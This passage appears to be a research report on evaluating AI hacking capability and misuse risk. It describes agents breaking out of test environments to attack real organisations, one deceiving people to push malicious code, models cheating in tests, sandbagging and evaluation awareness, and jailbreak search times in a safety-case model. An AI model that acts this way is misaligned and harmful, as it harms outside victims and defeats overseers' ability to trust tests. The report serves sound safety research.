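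Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is also the payoff an attacker needs from each success to break even. At $60 per attempt and a 5% success rate, it would be $1,200. A criminal who expects to steal $10,000 could afford that, and so could a professional security tester's client. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants the cheapest break-in would set the budget near the lowest point, but a tester who wants to measure the most a model can do needs a larger one.

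Prices will probably matter less over time. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking and far cheaper to use. Developers also can't ban people who run these models privately, because they don't need an account.

### The cap behind the published trend

AISI measures its published trend in hacking ability with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. The trend tracks the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend.

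The token cap makes models look weaker and progress look slower. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the 4.7-month doubling trend steepened by the same amount, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

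The trend steepens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This holds back newer models more, since they are the ones that could have finished those tasks.

AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones under the same conditions, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The 14-hour estimate already has this problem, because when AISI published the trend, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. The capped trend compares models fairly at 2.5 million tokens, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker with $60 could do.

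### What the simulated networks lack

The Last Ones range has no security staff or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

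Later ranges added some of the missing defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

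| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under AISI's March limit of 50 million, at least half of the model's runs would have counted as failures.

AISI attaches major caveats to these results. It had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's protections, and the network lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, in what it calls "a position of assumed compromise". The next version will test one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should show how much initial access matters.

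Both Astra models scored 100% on the range, but it still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack, so being slow cost them only money. This may hide a large difference between the two models. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An agent that needed 15.4 hours would finish unnoticed about 45% of the time, and one that needed 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. The 5% is invented, and an agent might work faster or more quietly if it had to. Extra tokens probably also help less on a defended network, because a longer attack gives the defenders more time to notice it.

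Irregular's results also suggest that models are worse at avoiding notice than at breaking in. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 100% on network attack tasks and 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular also runs tests on real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences. GPT-6 Astra found serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any that were fully hardened. The same model beat Zero Energy every time, so "hardened" covers very different levels of defence.

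Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Zero Energy tests give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

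### Agents and professionals on a live network

A real network has years of forgotten machines and odd settings that a simulation rarely reproduces. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They gave several AI agents the same job and scored all participants on how serious the flaws they found were and how hard those flaws were to find and exploit.

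ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, came second overall when it used a mix of models, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It divides the work among several agents, keeps notes and checks findings before reporting them. The table compares three harnesses that all used GPT-5.

| Harness | Score on the live network | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
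| CyAgent | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

On a benchmark of small, self-contained hacking exercises, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attributed the gap to chance. A tester who had tried both only on small exercises would have concluded that the choice of harness hardly mattered.

Part of the difference on the live network came from how long each agent kept working. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, and the researchers scored its first ten. The harness also affected refusals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused the task, but ARTEMIS ran the same Claude model without a refusal. The researchers ran each harness only once with each choice of models, so another run could change the ranking.

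Running ARTEMIS with GPT-5 for 16 hours cost $291, or about $18 an hour. The version with a mix of models cost about $59 an hour, and Lin and colleagues give $60 an hour for a professional. The agents' reports were less reliable than the professionals', with only 55% of findings valid for the GPT-5 version and 82% for the mixed one. The agents also had trouble using graphical programs, which led ARTEMIS to miss a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. An attacker who knows where to look could therefore find more flaws with the agent than the main test suggests.

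Even this test did not measure how defenders would respond, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals also had only about ten hours of active work, while most such tests last one or two weeks.

### A staging copy with real alarms

AISI came closer to measuring detection when it tested its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise on a separate staging copy of the platform, which had the same detection systems but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher should not see.

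One model found a way to do this by combining five steps, and the tokens cost less than £150. AISI's engineers say a routine review would probably have missed the method. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials.

This shows that better monitoring can detect an AI attacker, but AISI does not report how soon the alerts came or whether staff could have acted before the agent reached the data. The agent also had no stated reason to avoid detection. An agent that tried to avoid it might have set off fewer alerts or failed to complete the five steps.

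### Which omissions understate risk

Token caps, simple harnesses and the absence of human help all make agents look less dangerous than they could be. In the tests described here, an attacker can get past the token caps for a few hundred dollars at most, and can replace a simple harness with a better one, such as ARTEMIS, which its developers have released publicly. Blocking internet access, as AISI did in Zero Energy, probably also makes agents look less dangerous, since a real attacker can look things up. AISI allows open internet access in some other tests because a capable human attacker would have it, although agents have sometimes used such access to reach systems outside a test.

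Testing agents without defenders, letting them make noise and starting them inside the network all make them look more dangerous. Switching off safeguards does too, at least when an attacker would have to use the public version of a closed model. Safeguards may not make this difference for long, because Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027.

These errors matter for different targets, so they don't cancel out. A small firm with old software and nobody watching its network resembles The Last Ones, so a capped test probably understates its risk. For a bank with staff on duty all night, the test's lack of defenders probably matters more, and a 100% success rate in Zero Energy is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed there. The simulated networks are also small and tidy, which could bias the result in either direction, because a large, untidy network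 has more flaws but is harder to search.

In April, AISI said it planned cyber ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It could measure the effect of defenders by running the same agents on the same network with and without a response team, using several token budgets in each case. It would also need to tell the agents that detection ends the attack, so that they have a reason to avoid being detected.

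## Realistic test environments that reached live systems

AISI cut its Zero Energy range off from the internet, which made the test safer but less like a real break-in. An agent in a sealed environment lacks the tools and outside services it would have in deployment, and it may notice that the emails, files and websites around it are fake. An open environment avoids these problems, but an agent that misbehaves there can harm people outside the test.

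Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the same dilemma at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Testers often can't rebuild all the outside systems that an agent's tools depend on. If they let an unreleased model act on the real systems, the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during hacking tests.

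### When a model recognises a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that such a model may change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the tester wants. The developer could then overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model could appear less dangerous than it is. It could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

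Agents can learn a lot about a test from inside it. In April 2026, AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent inferred who was operating it, identified AISI by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Newer models also seem to recognise tests more easily. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, capable models spot contradictory tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

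Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the same concern. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because the methods for measuring recognition are imperfect. A model that recognises a test might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real work at the company and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It also relies on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring of deployed models. Business Standard gives no figures on whether the new scenarios predict real behaviour better.

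OpenAI found that six of its models were all worse at heeding warnings in a test than in real use, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the November study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the models' test results with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised Codex logs. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

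The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that expects a prompt injection may well mistake a genuine warning for a planted instruction. OpenAI says its experiments support this kind of explanation, but Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

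Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help a buyer choose between them. It was much less useful for predicting how often a model would ignore warnings. The overall success rate in the test was 46.1%, and adding the smallest and largest gaps gives a range of 56% to 84% in deployment.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues built their tests from real ChatGPT conversations to try to remove the clues that give a test away. The conversations came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers first removed identifying details. They then cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often the model misbehaved in these replies, for example by deceiving the user about a tool. After the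 model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations to check their predictions.

They also asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or ordinary use. Separately, they measured what OpenAI calls metagaming, reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task.

| Material | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
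| Real conversations with new replies | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 usually recognised the traditional tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to think about how it will be graded, which is called metagaming. GPT-5.2 identified 99.9% of the records from a mathematics exam as tests, but only 1.5% of those records contained metagaming. In the tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the rates were 62% and 76%.

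The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. But across 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so realism matters here even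 when the model does not detect that it is being tested.

A sample of ordinary conversations will also often miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in a million replies, a sample of 300,000 replies has only a 26% chance of containing a single case. Few of the users will be skilled attackers, so the method can't replace red teaming. Williams and colleagues still recommend traditional tests for rare and severe failures.

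Outsiders can run a less accurate version using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The researchers' predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on systems outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues tested a solution on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the agent under test called a tool, a second model generated a plausible response, so the agent couldn't change any outside systems.

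The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to some network services. Another model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the second model had all of them.

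This result may not last, because the judge was GPT-5.4 and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against it. OpenAI acknowledges in its December publication that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation to a capable model, even when the task comes from real use.

The method also works less well when the agent departs from the original session, and an agent looking for a new way into a network will probably do so very quickly. Hacking tests therefore tend to use working software and simulated networks, and some have included a connection to the real internet.

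### What the testers believed about isolation

OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's incidents on 21 July. Its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case that the institute's security staff discovered on 28 July.

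| Tester | What the designers believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The environment was isolated | It had a flaw that nobody knew about, and the models got out |
| Anthropic, with its partner Irregular | The agents had no internet access | A misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open |
| AISI | The agents would use their internet access to download tools | Some agents used it against real people and organisations |

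Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In four runs, the fictional company Claude was meant to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude published harmful software that 15 real systems ran before the host removed it about an hour later. In the last, Claude couldn't reach its intended target and broke into another company's application instead.

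The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them until the review in July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The danger was concentrated in a few faulty environments, so the risk was much higher than average in those tests and much lower in properly sealed ones.

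AISI's case involved far fewer runs: 122, across seven models, in a comparison of two cyber ranges with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

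The 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way on its own, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think the error fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

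AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI later admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

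AISI sells no models and blames several of its own choices for what happened. Its account is therefore hard to reconcile with a suspicion that the legal news service Out-Law reports among some commentators, that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

### When a model mistakes a real system for a test

Anthropic had told its agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dropped this objection, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model will correctly recognize a test and behave differently because of it.

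The other two models recognised that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 did so in all four of its runs, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest of the three models, which Anthropic hadn't released, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair explanation of how the agents reached the internet, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had the information it needed to stop. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths to publish its software, regardless of what it believed.

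Anthropic sees some sign that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this. By contrast, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time entirely in simulation.

Making tests more realistic could make this kind of mistake more common. Anthropic points out that hacking tests often include realistic details, so an agent can't conclude from a realistic target that it has left the test. As testers get better at hiding the signs of a simulation, agents lose a way of telling when their actions have consequences. This does no harm while the environment stays sealed, but it makes a leak more dangerous. Realistic tests could also lead a deployed model to mistake a customer's live system for another test.

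These rates don't apply directly to public products, because Anthropic and AISI had both switched off safeguards that protect the released models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its agents did. The tests are more relevant to developers' own research, where staff may run powerful models with fewer restrictions. AISI considers such settings a growing source of risk.

### What the testers changed

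Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It then planned to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its partners' environments more thoroughly. It thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

AISI already controlled network access in detail in its other tests, and decided to do the same in its cyber ranges. Agents in the ranges used to have internet access by default, but staff must now justify granting it. The institute also began adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

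Neither Anthropic's account nor AISI's incident report measures how these changes affect test results. GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy without internet access, but weaker models might do noticeably worse without it.

Cutting off internet access can also make a result more accurate. Some agents search online for the answer to a test, so part of the drop in their scores without access comes from losing the chance to cheat. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its own published results.

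Clearer rules have a different drawback. A criminal wouldn't tell an agent to leave real people alone, so a test that forbids deception leaves out an important part of what the agent could do for a criminal. Testers could let the agent deceive simulated people instead, but they would have to make those people convincing.

When a monitor stops a run, testers have to decide how to score it. If AISI had stopped the 10 runs in its July test and counted them all as failures, the overall success rate could have fallen by up to eight percentage points. Leaving them out would avoid that drop but also remove some of the most persistent attempts. Reporting stopped runs separately lets readers see how much the scoring choice affects the result.

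AISI's September test shows that researchers can study attacks on outsiders without putting real outsiders at risk. The results are still hard to apply to deployment, because the agent may have recognised the simulation. A model that recognises a simulation might hold back because it is being tested, or attack because there is nobody to harm.

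## From red-team effort to deployment risk: a safety case and the EU code

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm people will do with it. An attack success rate isn't enough to estimate that harm, because it leaves out how many people will try, how long they will persist and what they could do without the model. One way to connect the success rate to harm is a safety case, a structured argument that splits a broad claim about safety into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

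Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. They assume that without safeguards the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to enable such harm, and has to show the safeguards work.

### The claims

The main claim is that the guarded assistant does not add more than a chosen amount of expected harm. Three narrower claims support it:

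- The assistant could exceed that amount only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The safeguards, and the developer's planned responses to new attacks, keep the risk from that route low enough.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The first claim therefore has to rule out serious help to trained chemists and organised groups. Its only support is expert judgement of the model's capability tests. Only the second claim depends on red teaming.

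### A red team stronger than novices

In the example, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant). Each red teamer's curve shows how many requests the assistant had fulfilled for them after each hour they spent evading safeguards.

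The developer wants these curves to overstate what novices could do, so the test has to favour the attackers. Clymer and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Skill.** Red teamers must be better on average than novice attackers. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and also runs a public bounty.
- **Resources.** They can use anything a novice could, including other AI models, hired help, a cash budget and jailbreaks for sale on black markets.
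- **Information.** They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would.
- **Pay.** They earn large sums for getting past the whole system, including the monitoring that leads to bans. Contractors get a wage and a bonus, and bounty hunters earn money only when they succeed. None of them owns shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

The paper doesn't specify how much money counts as a large sum. Anthropic's first bounty paid an average of about $19 per hour of attack, which is probably not a large sum for skilled security professionals.

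This standard is lower than the one Nasr and colleagues argue for, which is that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker. The lower standard makes the test affordable, but a comparison of averages can miss an exceptional novice who finds a jailbreak and posts it for everyone else. Clymer and colleagues address this risk by continuing the red teaming after release.

Some of the rules make the test harsher than real use. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs answers in a useful order. They can also submit an answer for scoring every five minutes, while a novice may learn that an answer is wrong only when an experiment fails.

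Another rule corrects for red teamers working faster than real novices. In the example, the developer trains the safeguards against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red teamer with a working jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests before the next update. A real novice couldn't use the answers that quickly, and the experts in the example estimate that the most a novice could use is three a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

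### Turning bans into hours

In their main test, Clymer and colleagues simulate bans by telling red teamers when they would have lost an account and adding a penalty to their recorded time. They don't impose real bans because frequent ones would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic.

A second red team measures the size of that penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that a red team can't use, such as buying stolen identities. That adjustment could be large and is hard to check, but the method at least expresses the effect of bans in hours, the same unit as the rest of the test.

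### From hours to expected harm

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. For each situation (no assistant, an unguarded one or a guarded one), the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) is the chance that a novice who works for time t succeeds. The average is over the amounts of time novices are willing to spend. Uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

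Experts estimate a, D and how long novices will persist. They also estimate p(t) without the assistant, and use capability tests to estimate it for the unguarded one. The red team's results then give p(t) for the guarded assistant:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests fulfilled so far, Q is the number a novice would make per week with the unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. A novice with 50 answers from the guarded assistant is as close to success as one with 50 from the unguarded assistant, but has taken longer to get there.

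All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year and spend an average of 20 working weeks of 40 hours on each, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant and 0.4 points with the unguarded assistant. Novices make ten requests a week.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
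|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | $100 million | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 8% | $400 million | $300 million |
| Universal jailbreak after 7 hours | 7.9% | $397 million | $297 million |
| Universal jailbreak after 70 hours | 7.3% | $365 million | $265 million |
| 4 hours of evasion per request | 4% | $200 million | $100 million |
| The same, plus 2 hours per request for bans | 3.2% | $160 million | $60 million |
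| 12 hours of evasion per request | 2% | $100 million | $0 |

With four hours of evasion per request, ten requests take an extra 40 hours, so each week of progress takes two weeks. Bans add two hours per request if, for example, an attacker loses an account every four requests and needs eight hours to replace it.

The universal jailbreaks do far more damage because the attacker has to find them only once. Seven hours barely delays a 20-week project, and even 70 hours removes only about an eighth of the uplift. Safeguards that an attacker has to beat again for every request protect much better, even if each request takes only a few hours. For the same reason, bans and quick repairs may matter more than how long the first jailbreak takes to find.

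The equation is also misleading when the safeguards are very strong. At 20 hours per request, the uplift in this example would be about −$33 million, which wrongly implies that the assistant protects people. The result is negative because the model assumes that novices keep using the assistant even when they would do better without it. A developer should count such cases as zero, or slow attackers will appear to cancel out the harm done by fast ones.

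### The assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". The table gives one way each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of work | The assistant reveals a quicker route |
| A fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over the year | A publicised jailbreak tempts more people to try |
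| Attempts are independent | One attacker shares a method with the others |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time needed | It makes a successful attack more damaging |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order, but more slowly | They look up the guarded answers elsewhere |
| Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more | They use software that can act on thousands |

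The developer can offset some of these failures with cautious inputs, such as twice as many attempts as the experts expect. But the effects of cautious inputs multiply, so doubling the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success would make the estimated harm eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

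The case also depends on how quickly the developer can respond to a new attack. In the example, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month of a warning that the risk will become too high. When the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was quick enough. That delay depends on the inputs. In the invented example above, every week of work counts equally, so a universal jailbreak would immediately raise expected harm from $160 million to almost $400 million a year, adding about $20 million in the first month.

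A month is far too slow for an attack that needs only one answer or one action. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### How long experts need

Few published tests report anything like these curves. The nearest common measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For biological misuse requests, an expert needed about ten minutes to find one in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

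The improvement applies to only some systems and requests. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works at the institute, says his team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests (Davies, 2025). On recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer who reported only the biological result would give a very misleading picture of the model's other safeguards.

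Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One problem with the 40-fold rise is that the two times cover different work. The expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. The second system required a new attack. Once that attack becomes public, the next person may also need only minutes.

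Search time also depends on luck. If searches succeed at random after an average of seven hours, one in ten will succeed within about 45 minutes and one in ten will take more than 16 hours. Attackers also improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so a later test could take the same time on a much better-defended model.

The times also don't measure what a novice could do. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop an attack like the second one, but doesn't estimate how much longer. A novice with money might hire an expert instead. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400, which the novice in the safety case could easily afford. The institute also cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

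The result also depends on whose time the tester counts. In Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 bounty, each jailbreak that answered every question took an average of 27 hours, excluding the time of people who searched and found nothing. Anthropic's public demonstration a year earlier took about 925 hours per success, counting everyone's time. The first kind of figure is closer to the time a successful attacker spends, and the second is closer to the time a criminal group would have to pay for if it hired people without knowing who would succeed.

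### How much AI helps novices

The uplift model also requires an estimate of how much the unguarded assistant raises a novice's chance of success. A randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, published in 2026, shows how uncertain that estimate is. Of the novices who had help from mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a 78% reduction in the chance of success to a 2.8-fold increase, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped but doesn't rule out a large benefit. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

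In the invented example, novices without the assistant cause $100 million of expected harm a year. If the unguarded assistant multiplied their success by 2.8, it would add $180 million. If it made no difference to their success, it would add nothing, however weak its safeguards were. Measuring jailbreak time ten times better would do little to narrow that range.

The UK AI Security Institute found a much clearer effect on written work. The odds of producing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

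The two results are compatible because writing instructions is only one step. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks and a model may help with only some of them. If most people who can do the laboratory work could write a protocol without a model, better protocols would add little to overall success. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025, so a developer can't safely treat the trial's result as current.

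### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. These providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, although the code states that following it is not conclusive proof. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, following the code is optional, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

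Its most direct provision on test conditions is Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do. Companies that sign the code agree to reduce the risk that a test understates a model's abilities, for instance by adapting its computing, rate limits, tools and surrounding software. They must at least match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario
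- the model's expected use, including the software and tools that customers are likely to give it

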